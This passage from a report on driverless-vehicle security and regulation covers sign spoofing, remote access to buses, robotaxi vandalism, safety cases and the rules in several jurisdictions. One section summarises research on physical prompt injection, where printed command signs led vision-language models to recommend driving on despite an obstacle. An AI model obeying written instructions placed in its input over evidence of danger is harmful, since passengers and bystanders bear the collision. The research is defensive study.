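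*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four car models from leading brands in the United States. They used published methods to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from the cars. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6%, mostly against research software.

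One likely reason is that the commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a stop sign, an alteration has to prevent detection every time the software checks for signs. If the software checks 20 times and each check is independent, an alteration that works on 90% of checks would hide the sign completely only 12% of the time. But the same memory makes fake signs more effective. Under the same assumptions, a fake sign that is detected on 10% of checks would be detected at least once in 88% of cases.

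These cars had drivers who could see the signs. A robotaxi may instead be able to use a detailed map to check where to expect a stop sign. A map helps less with temporary signs at roadworks, which the vehicle has to obey even though they aren't on any map.

#### Software that understands written instructions

Some developers want to use vision-language models, which take in images and text and respond in text, to help vehicles handle unusual scenes. Because these models can read signs such as "road closed", someone who wants to cause a crash could try to mislead the vehicle by displaying a written instruction.

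In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested signs that gave commands to the vehicle. Simple signs often failed, so the researchers used a computer search to find more effective ones. In tests with images of real streets, a research driving system issued the command the attacker wanted up to 81.8% of the time.

The researchers then printed signs for a small robotic vehicle and tested two general-purpose models on photographs from its camera. Another robot was blocking the vehicle's path, so the correct answer was to stop.

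| Model | Wrongly told to proceed, no sign | Sign on the other robot | Sign nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL | 17% | 54% | 42% |

In one answer, GPT-4o mentioned that the vehicle might collide with something but still recommended moving forward because the sign suggested it was safe. The model had enough information to reject the sign. A separate braking system that ignored written instructions would have given the vehicle another chance to stop.

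GPT-4o dates from 2024 and neither model had special training in driving, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a sign would fool a current robotaxi. Burbano and colleagues suggest filtering out suspicious text or training models to resist it, but tested neither defence. They point out that a vehicle that ignored all writing could not obey a road worker's sign. A vehicle also can't require proof of identity, as a home device might, because anyone may need to direct traffic in an emergency.

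*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) shows both kinds of error using edited street scenes. A model told to drive ahead turned right because a billboard read "TURN RIGHT". When told to drive forward past a "Road Closed" sign, it ignored the sign. The proposed defence checks the text against the rest of the scene. In a drone test, it rejected a misleading sign because people were visible on the rooftop where the drone was supposed to land. The same check should work when a sign directs a car towards a pedestrian, but it would be harder to apply to a false detour with no visible danger ahead.

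### Networks and remote links

In the best-known attack on a car's internal network, in July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used a Jeep Cherokee's mobile connection to reach its controls from miles away. A journalist who had agreed to take part was driving it on a motorway when they made the accelerator stop working. They also disabled the brakes at low speed in a car park. The maker, Fiat Chrysler, recalled 1.4 million vehicles, and the mobile network operator blocked the route they had used.

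The hacked Jeep was an ordinary production car, so the demonstration is stronger evidence than a test on a component. The journalist knew that something was wrong and could still steer, whereas a driverless vehicle would need software to recognise a false command and a separate means of stopping. The Jeep connected to the outside world through its entertainment system. Designers now try to keep such systems apart from the brakes and steering, but an automated vehicle needs a computer that controls the brakes and steering, and that computer has to receive updates.

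An attack may also start from inside the car. The review *Safeguarding connected autonomous vehicle communication* (2025) lists the diagnostic socket that mechanics use as one way into a vehicle's network. A taxi driver would probably notice a passenger plugging something in. A camera in a robotaxi may record it, but someone must be watching or software must raise an alarm before the next passenger gets in.

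#### Losing the connection

*Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (2025) describes tests in which a fake mobile base station cut a Tesla off from the company's servers. The car connected to the fake station in 90% to 100% of attempts, depending on the station's signal strength. It did not return to a real network while the researchers watched, so it could not report its location or receive updates or remote unlocking commands.

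The test used a consumer car, which doesn't need a connection to keep driving. A driverless car cut off in this way would also lose remote assistance. If it stopped where it was, anyone with a fake base station could block a road.

Some vehicles also exchange radio messages with each other or with traffic lights. *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact of a C-V2X Denial-of-Service Flooding* (2026) notes that earlier attacks had blocked up to 90% of a target's messages, but that the researchers had not studied how this affected the vehicles' movement. The paper examines that effect for a flood of false radio traffic that, in some conditions, lets only about a fifth of traffic-light messages through. Such an attack would matter most to vehicles that use radio to follow each other closely, because they would have to rely on their own sensors and would keep their spacing less well. It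 would matter less to a robotaxi that reads traffic lights with its cameras.

#### False advice

Blocking remote assistance is easier to test than impersonating it, and no company has published the results of an independent attempt to break into its assistance system. An intruder probably could not make most driverless vehicles hit something in plain view, because the vehicle's own software checks the advice it receives. But a Waymo accepted a remote agent's honest mistake about a school bus. An intruder could have caused the same error with a false answer, and could send that answer to many cars.

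The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that overseas centres add to the risk because foreign laws may apply to them instead of US cybersecurity requirements. This is a fair concern about who could compel a centre to hand over data or access, but it doesn't show that a centre in the Philippines is easier to break into than one in Arizona. To judge that, outsiders would need to know what each agent's computer can do and whether an unusual run of answers triggers an alarm.

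### The bus that its maker could reach

An attacker who controlled a fleet's software updates could do more damage than one with a laser. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025) lists malicious updates and tampering with data from central servers as threats but does not test them. The closest real-world test examined what a manufacturer could do with its legitimate access.

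Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding area, tested two electric buses inside a mountain in 2025 to isolate them from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Both are built for human drivers. Ruter released its findings in late October.

According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, Yutong could access the bus's battery and power controls over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. The access was for diagnostics and software updates, but in theory Yutong could also use it to stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus had no remote updates, and according to ScandAsia, changing its software required a physical connection.

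Fortune (2025) reported that the test had shown that Yutong could turn the buses off remotely, whereas Ruter said only that this was possible "in theory". The cameras on the buses were not connected to the internet, so they could not send pictures. Experts also found weaknesses in an update platform that Yutong and other companies used. The platform's provider has since fixed these weaknesses, but an outsider who exploited them might have gained some of the access that Yutong had.

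Yutong rejected the allegation and called remote control "technically impossible". Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports that, according to the company, its communications unit has no physical connection to the steering, brakes or propulsion. Yutong added that it updates buses only with the operator's approval, that the updates affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions, and that it stores European data in Frankfurt.

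The two accounts agree more than the headlines suggest, because Ruter did not allege that Yutong could steer or brake a bus from China. They disagree about battery power, and a bus that loses it cannot drive, whatever its communications unit connects to. An independent laboratory could settle this by sending the relevant commands to a bus on a test track and publishing whether it stopped.

Ruter's solution was fairly simple, because the bus had only one connection between its critical systems and the outside world. Ruter began introducing controls that can cut this connection or delay signals, so it can inspect an update before the bus receives it. It warned that more integrated buses would be harder to protect. A robotaxi is already much more integrated, and delaying its updates would also delay fixes like the one Waymo made after its cars passed school buses.

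Sustainable Bus argues that the risk comes from remote updates rather than the country of manufacture, and notes that a new Mercedes bus can also be updated remotely. This is true of accidents and outside attackers, who can exploit a weakness in any maker's system. The argument is less convincing if a government orders a company to misuse its access, because the laws that bind the company then matter.

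The British government was less alarmed about Chinese-made buses than some of its critics. In January 2026, a member of the House of Lords said he understood that officials had confirmed a flaw in the buses, but the minister replied that the review was still under way, according to Westminster Brief. In May, the transport secretary wrote that the risk was managed, according to Beyond the Vote's summary, *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). About 600 of England's 30,000 buses came from Yutong, and they received updates in a workshop instead of remotely. Yutong's British dealer told routeone that updates also need the operator's written permission. Those arrangements suit a bus that returns to a depot every night, but a company with thousands of robotaxis would take far longer to correct a dangerous fault this way than remotely.

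### Fires, blockades and theft

People have interfered with driverless cars in simpler ways than the laboratory attacks. In San Francisco in 2023, activists found that they could immobilise a robotaxi by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. A crowd set fire to an empty Waymo in the city's Chinatown in February 2024. Gioino reports that demonstrators burned at least six more during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025. Activists claimed that Waymo shared its camera footage with the police. The company suspended service downtown and paused it again during later protests, so riders lost many more trips than the burned cars alone would have provided.

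An attacker can disrupt a driverless car service without damaging a car. Waymo's robotaxis can't close their own doors, and the company has paid delivery couriers to shut doors that passengers left open. In 2025, the programmer Riley Walz described how about 50 people had used the app as any customer would to order Waymos to the same dead-end street in San Francisco at once. A company can limit the number of cars it sends to one street, but it has to anticipate the tactic.

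Such interference becomes more serious when there is a passenger. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo and harassed the woman inside while the car waited for them to move. A human driver could have reversed, shouted or driven off as soon as a gap opened. The car will not drive at a pedestrian, which protects everyone else but also lets an aggressor hold it in place.

Stealing the whole vehicle is harder, because the company can track and disable it. Los Angeles police arrested a man in January 2025 after he got into a Waymo and tried unsuccessfully to drive it away. Thieves have more to gain from a truck's cargo. CargoNet, which collects crime reports from the freight industry, recorded 3,625 incidents in the United States and Canada in 2024, with an average loss of about $200,000. That total includes frauds in which criminals pose as hauliers to collect a load, so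 it can't be used to estimate the risk to a truck with no one in the cab.

Removing the driver could raise or lower the risk of theft. A truck is an easy target while it is parked, and a driverless truck doesn't need the ten-hour rest stop that a lone driver has to take on a long route. Suppose it breaks down once in 20 trips and waits three hours for a crew, an average of nine minutes a trip. Even if an hour unattended is 20 times as risky as an hour parked with a driver asleep in the cab, the average risk per trip would equal that of three hours parked with a sleeping driver, compared with ten for the human-driven truck. This advantage would disappear if thieves learned to make driverless trucks stop, for instance by boxing them in with two cars. No operator has published data on enough empty-cab miles to show whether thieves will do so.

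Confirmed intrusions into driverless fleets are much harder to find. No official account has linked the Wuhan stoppage to an attack, and the San Francisco blackout had a known cause. But companies don't have to disclose every attempted or successful intrusion, and a large company may consider a brief one too minor to report to investors. The lack of public cases is therefore weaker evidence that no intrusions occurred than a lack of publicly known fires would be that there were no fires, because bystanders can film a fire.

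### Rules for connected vehicles

UN Regulation 155 is the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity. To get a vehicle type approved, a manufacturer must show that it has a system for identifying and managing cyber risks and has applied it to that type. Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must also watch for attacks, respond to them and report to the authorities. The European Union has applied the regulation to all new cars, vans, trucks and buses since July 2024. The United Kingdom introduced it in November 2025, together with UN Regulation 156 on software updates, according to a British minister's written answer to Parliament (Lightwood, *Buses*, 2026).

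Regulation 155 mostly governs how a company manages risk. It does not set a maximum success rate for laser attacks, and approval does not mean that a vehicle cannot be hacked. The regulation also does not prevent a manufacturer from keeping remote access to its own vehicles. Yutong's British dealer told routeone that all the company's vehicles in Europe comply with the regulation. If so, a bus can comply even though its operator worries that the maker could switch it off.

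The United States has no equivalent approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA's cybersecurity advice is voluntary. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a separate rule on who supplies the technology. From model year 2027, it bans the sale of cars whose automated driving or communications software comes from companies with specified links to China or Russia, and from model year 2030 it also covers communications hardware. Makers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there.

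The rule as issued excludes vehicles over 10,000 pounds, including the trucks Aurora runs. It covers driving software but not lidars. The ban reduces the chance that a foreign government could use a supplier to reach a fleet, but does not address mistakes in American software. The Jeep that Miller and Valasek broke into would have been just as vulnerable under the ban.

It can be hard to decide where a vehicle comes from. For Waymo's new van, the Chinese group Geely builds the base vehicle and Waymo supplies the driving system. Self Driving Cars 360 reports that federal legislators have scrutinized this arrangement, and that Waymo says its driving software is isolated from the vehicle's manufacturer. An inspector could check this claim by examining every connection between the software and the manufacturer, as Ruter did with its buses.

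### Why there are so few known attacks

Laboratory results differ from results on the street partly because researchers may test one sensor or sign reader on its own. An attack that fools that part may fail against a complete vehicle, as 28 of the 30 combinations did in the commercial sign tests. None of the laser and sign studies described here attacked a commercial driverless fleet, so their high success rates do not measure the danger to a robotaxi passenger. The studies do show which defences a company should have to demonstrate.

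Lack of motive is probably a bigger reason that laser attacks on driverless vehicles aren't common. Someone who wants to stop a robotaxi can stand in front of it, and someone who wants to hurt people has easier ways to do it than aiming a laser at a moving sensor. The attacker would also have to be near a vehicle covered in cameras. Sato and colleagues suggest that somebody might still try because a successful laser attack could damage public trust in the technology, rather than just one car as a thrown rock would.

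Some attacks may have gone unnoticed. If an attacker fakes an obstacle and a car brakes for a second, the braking looks like an ordinary software error to anyone outside the company. The sensor records might show the difference, but only if an engineer looked for it.

These explanations are reassuring about lasers and signs, which threaten a few vehicles at a time, but much less so about central servers. Suppose ten companies had each run a driverless fleet for three years without an intruder taking control. The risk should be measured per year of a fleet's operation, not per mile, and this record would cover only 30 such years. By the rule of three, the yearly risk for each fleet could still be as high as 10%. At that rate, an average of one of the ten companies would lose control of its fleet each year. The real risk may be far lower, but it also changes as fleets grow, because attackers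 have more reason to break into a system that controls 20,000 cars than one that controls 200.

Companies could produce better evidence without waiting for an attack. They could give independent specialists a production vehicle on a closed track and a copy of its supporting servers to try to hack, then publish how much access the specialists gained and how long the company took to notice. Detection time is especially important without a driver, because nobody in the vehicle will report a problem.

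## What must be shown before the driver is removed

Before a company removes the driver, it has no driverless miles of its own, so it tests the software in simulation, stages dangerous situations on a closed track and logs miles with a safety driver aboard. It then combines the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use, such as carrying passengers in one city in dry weather.

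In simulation, engineers can test thousands of variations of one near miss overnight, but the simulated pedestrians move only as a model allows. A track test uses real brakes and sensors, though the pedestrian is a dummy and the engineers know when it will step out. Supervised driving on public roads exposes the software to real traffic, but some dangers seldom come up, and the safety driver may take over before anyone learns what the software would have done.

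### One claim, from argument to evidence

Aurora published its safety case framework in 2021. The main claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support this, including that the vehicles are fail-safe, meaning they stay acceptably safe when something breaks. The framework contains no test results, so the evidence and numbers in this example are invented.

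To show that a truck will stop safely if its long-range lidar fails at 65 mph, the company has to establish everything in the left-hand column.

| What the truck must do | Possible evidence | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that the lidar has failed | Engineers unplug the lidar or corrupt its data | A dirty lidar keeps sending plausible data |
| Drive with the remaining sensors | Replays of recorded drives without the lidar data | Spray blinds the cameras at the same time |
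| Reach a suitable place to stop | Track tests of pulling onto a shoulder | A bridge has no shoulder |
| Stay safe until a crew arrives | Tests of the warning lights, records of recovery times | The crew is hours away |

Driving with only the remaining sensors is difficult because the truck must first slow down. Suppose those sensors can recognise a stopped car from only 60 metres. The truck can stop within that distance from about 45 mph, but if it brakes gently, it needs about 110 metres to slow to that speed. Until then, it is going too fast to stop for an obstacle first detected at 60 metres.

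How much this matters depends on whether lidar failures and obstacles are independent, so a reviewer needs to check that assumption as well as the arithmetic. Suppose the lidar fails once in 100,000 miles and a truck meets an obstacle in its lane once in 1,000 miles. If the events are independent, they will coincide within those 110 metres only about once in 1.5 billion miles, which the company could argue is too rare to matter. But if one lidar failure in 100 happens because debris from an obstacle ahead hits the sensor, they will coincide about once in 10 million miles, roughly 150 times as often.

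The number of tests matters too. If the company stages 300 lidar failures and the truck stops safely each time, the rule of three puts the chance that it fails to stop safely below 1%, for failures like those staged. With 30 safe stops in 30 tests, the limit is 10%. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarises United Nations working papers on vehicle rules, describes a European Commission proposal for guidance on testing such responses. The proposal encourages manufacturers to explain which scenarios they chose and how many, but drops a reference to statistical methods for choosing the number.

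A company can also prove a claim about its car and still miss a danger. After a collision, Cruise's robotaxi pulled out of traffic, as its designers intended, and dragged a woman along the road. The car would probably have passed a track test of whether it could pull over after a side impact. Finding the danger required someone to ask when the car should not pull over, and the people who wrote the claim may be the least likely to ask that question.

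### Whether simulation predicts the real world

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont and colleagues simulated a car meeting a pedestrian at a crossing, varied the details, and then repeated selected cases on a test track with a real automated car and a dummy. About 63% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and about 7% of those that were safe in simulation turned out to be unsafe.

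The simulator was therefore useful for choosing what to test on the track, but too unreliable to replace track tests. The experiment covered one car and one type of encounter, and simulators have improved since 2020, so the 7% does not describe the ones companies use now. Each company would have to measure its own simulator's error rate.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a late change to the UN's rules, proposed in June, would make manufacturers document what each simulation system covers and identify its limitations. A company could go further by publishing a forecast before it releases new software to its supervised cars. It would use simulation to predict how often the cars will brake hard or need help over the next million miles, then report what happened. Bad forecasts would be a reason to distrust the simulator, though good forecasts of such common events would not prove that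 it simulates rare crashes well.

### What 50,000 test miles can show

California requires companies to test their vehicles with a safety driver and then without one before applying to deploy them. Companies must complete 50,000 miles in each phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and submit a safety case (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*).

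These distances are too short to show much about injuries. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, or 0.19 in 50,000 miles. A fleet that matched them would have an 83% chance of finishing a phase without an injury crash, and a fleet ten times as dangerous would still have a 15% chance. The longer distance for trucks is about as weak a test, because trucks have fewer injury crashes per mile.

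The mileage requirement can keep out software that makes serious mistakes every few thousand miles. For rarer mistakes, the state has to rely on the safety case and on warning signs that are more common than injuries, such as hard braking.

### The Cybercab audit

The US government does not test driving software before a company releases it. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. Many of those standards were written when every car had a driver.

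On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA that the cars complied with all applicable standards. The agency opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply.

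A week later NHTSA sent Tesla a legal order with 21 requests. Under the federal brake standard, "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control", and the agency asked how a car without a brake pedal meets that requirement. CarScoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026) reports that NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had attached temporary controls to certify the car and, if so, how it could lawfully remove them. Tesla must hand over any evidence that the cars do not comply, even from tests it considers invalid. Reviewers of safety cases should demand the same, because a company has little reason to volunteer such evidence.

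Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers don't apply to a car without one. He puts the maximum penalty for failing to answer NHTSA's order fully and truthfully at $139 million. Tesla answered by the extended deadline of 30 October, but the public version contains only a statement that the whole file is confidential, according to Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. Outsiders therefore cannot judge Tesla's reasoning.

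Amazon's Zoox instead petitioned NHTSA for an exemption and won approval in July (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a new approach to exemptions, under which the agency can attach operating terms and change them as the system develops. A company that seeks an exemption can therefore come under closer federal supervision than one that certifies its own car.

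The audit will show little about how well the Cybercab drives, because nobody would be there to press a brake pedal even if it had one. A Tesla Model Y, which has ordinary pedals, can run driverless without raising this question. The missing controls matter more after a breakdown, because a firefighter cannot get in and drive the car away.

#### Federal rules still to come

Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that NHTSA proposed in June to rewrite the brake standard for cars without manual controls, but the existing standard stays in force until the agency finishes. In March, NHTSA began work on a performance standard for the driving system. The law requires that standard to be objective and practicable, which is difficult for a task as varied as city driving.

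In June, NHTSA also withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for reviewing driverless fleets, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). New guidance may cover safety cases, remote assistance and roadworks, but it will also be voluntary. The public comment period runs until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

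For now, federal oversight depends mostly on what happens after release. From mid-June to the end of 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems. NHTSA says its follow-up on reports about these systems and driver-assistance systems prompted seven recalls by July 2026 and contributed to seven investigations. The crash reports are useful, but they leave out stoppages that cause no crash.

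### California's powers after release

California's rules of April 2026 cover more than crashes. Companies must report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and mileage, and remote staff must meet training and qualification standards, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The state can also limit a company's fleet size, speed, locations or driving in bad weather, instead of choosing between a warning and a complete ban.

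The California DMV used such a power on 17 November, when it barred Waymo from freeways after its cars had driven through construction zones (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo had reported the problem five months earlier, in June, when it filed a recall over freeway construction zones. But the cars could still operate on other streets, where the evidence for them is much stronger.

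Emergency officials can also tell a company to clear an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave, Automotive Fleet reports. This would help only if the cars could follow the instruction. In the San Francisco blackout, a car stuck at a dark junction behind another Waymo could not have left, however quickly the company sent the message.

From July 2028, the California law SB 1246 will add fines of up to $10,000 when a vehicle obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The fines would have applied to the 40-minute ambulance delay during the blackout, but they would not apply to a 10-minute delay, which can also be deadly.

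### The careful and competent driver

Britain and the UN have set a stricter benchmark than the average human driver. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Act also provides for licensed operators, who are responsible for detecting and dealing with problems when nobody on board is in charge. It provides for inspectors to investigate incidents without assigning blame. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services before then.

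The UN text on automated driving systems requires a system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful" person, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Governments voted for two versions of it on 24 June 2026. The first, Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. They have six months from 30 July to object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027 (United Nations notice, 2026). The second is for countries including the United States. These countries would have to put it into national law, but can decline if they explain why (NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026)).

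Crash statistics cannot show that a vehicle drives as well as an attentive human, because the human crash rates used for comparison include drunk and distracted drivers. A company can instead model what an attentive driver would have done in a particular situation, as Waymo did after the Santa Monica collision, but the result depends on the speed it assumes for that driver. An approval authority has to examine assumptions like this as well as reaction times.

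The UN rules contain few fixed tests. A co-chair of the group that drafted them explained that they rely more on the company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This makes it harder for a company to tune its software to a known test, but two authorities could read the same safety case and reach different decisions.

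China is writing a mandatory national standard. The June draft covers lost connections and failed remote assistance. China's representative told the UN group that the standard builds on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

### What the rules cover besides crashes

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Check before release | Coverage beyond crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | In force | Manufacturer certifies equipment | No general requirement, guidance planned |
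| California | In force | Permits, test miles, safety case | Remote staff, system failures, immobilised vehicles |
| UK Act | Main system not yet in force | Government authorisation | Operators who must deal with problems on a trip |
| UN Regulation 185 | Approved in a vote, not in force | Safety case, audit and tests | Faults and traffic disruption |
| China | Draft, June version | Mandatory requirements | Lost connections and failed remote assistance |

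The largest omission from the UN rules is remote assistance, which the drafting group has listed as a topic for later. The group's draft guidance, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, covers part of the problem. It requires vehicles to have ways to respond to police and other officials, and lets manufacturers rely on remote staff or allow the official to drive. An official could not drive a car with no pedals unless it had some other means of control.

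The rules cover how a vehicle reaches a stop in more detail than how the stop is ended. Kröger and Brettin found that existing European rules leave the procedure for ending a stop largely to the manufacturer's operating manual. California collects records of immobilised vehicles, which will help it identify where the procedure fails, but only after the vehicles are on the road.

Approving one vehicle at a time also misses failures that appear only in a fleet. A single robotaxi that needs remote help at every traffic signal without power would pass a test easily, because someone would answer at once. An authority could test for fleet failures by having a company disconnect 50 cars at the same time on a closed site, or send its remote staff as many simulated requests as a blackout would produce. It would then count how many cars cleared the lane and how long the last one waited. This would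 cost far less than driving another million miles, which might never reveal how the fleet handles such an event.

### Approval first, or monitoring afterwards

The best argument for approval in advance is that other road users have not agreed to take part in a trial, yet they bear much of the harm if a company is wrong about its software. One fault can reach thousands of vehicles before anyone notices it. A regulator also has more influence before a service opens than after thousands of passengers depend on it.

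Those who favour releasing the vehicles and then monitoring them can point out that no test before release can establish a low death rate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that this would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Delay also leads to more crashes if the vehicles are safer than human drivers. Waymo's cars drove about 51 million miles in the spring of 2026 and, by the company's comparison, avoided roughly one serious crash every 5 million miles, so keeping them off the road for those three months would have meant about ten more serious crashes.

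That figure is available only because Waymo had already put its cars on the road and published their mileage. A regulator considering a new company does not know whether delay will increase or reduce deaths. Monitoring also works badly when nobody counts the harm or when companies withhold information, as Cruise did when it left the dragging out of its reports.

The evidence supports requiring some proof before release and gathering the rest afterward. Companies can demonstrate before release how a vehicle responds to a failed sensor, a lost connection or a police officer's signal, and a regulator has little reason to let them learn this on public streets. Death and injury rates have to be measured later, in small fleets that expand as they build a safety record. California can already limit fleet size, and NHTSA could do the same through the operating terms of an exemption, but NHTSA has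 no comparable terms for a company that certifies its own cars.

Approval also has to cover later software updates. Waymo's school-bus fault was introduced in an update, so testing for an approval granted a month earlier would not have found it. The UN group still lists software updates among the topics it needs to work on. One workable rule would require companies to repeat their failure tests for every update that changes how the vehicle drives, and to send the regulator the results before installing the update on more than a small part of the fleet.
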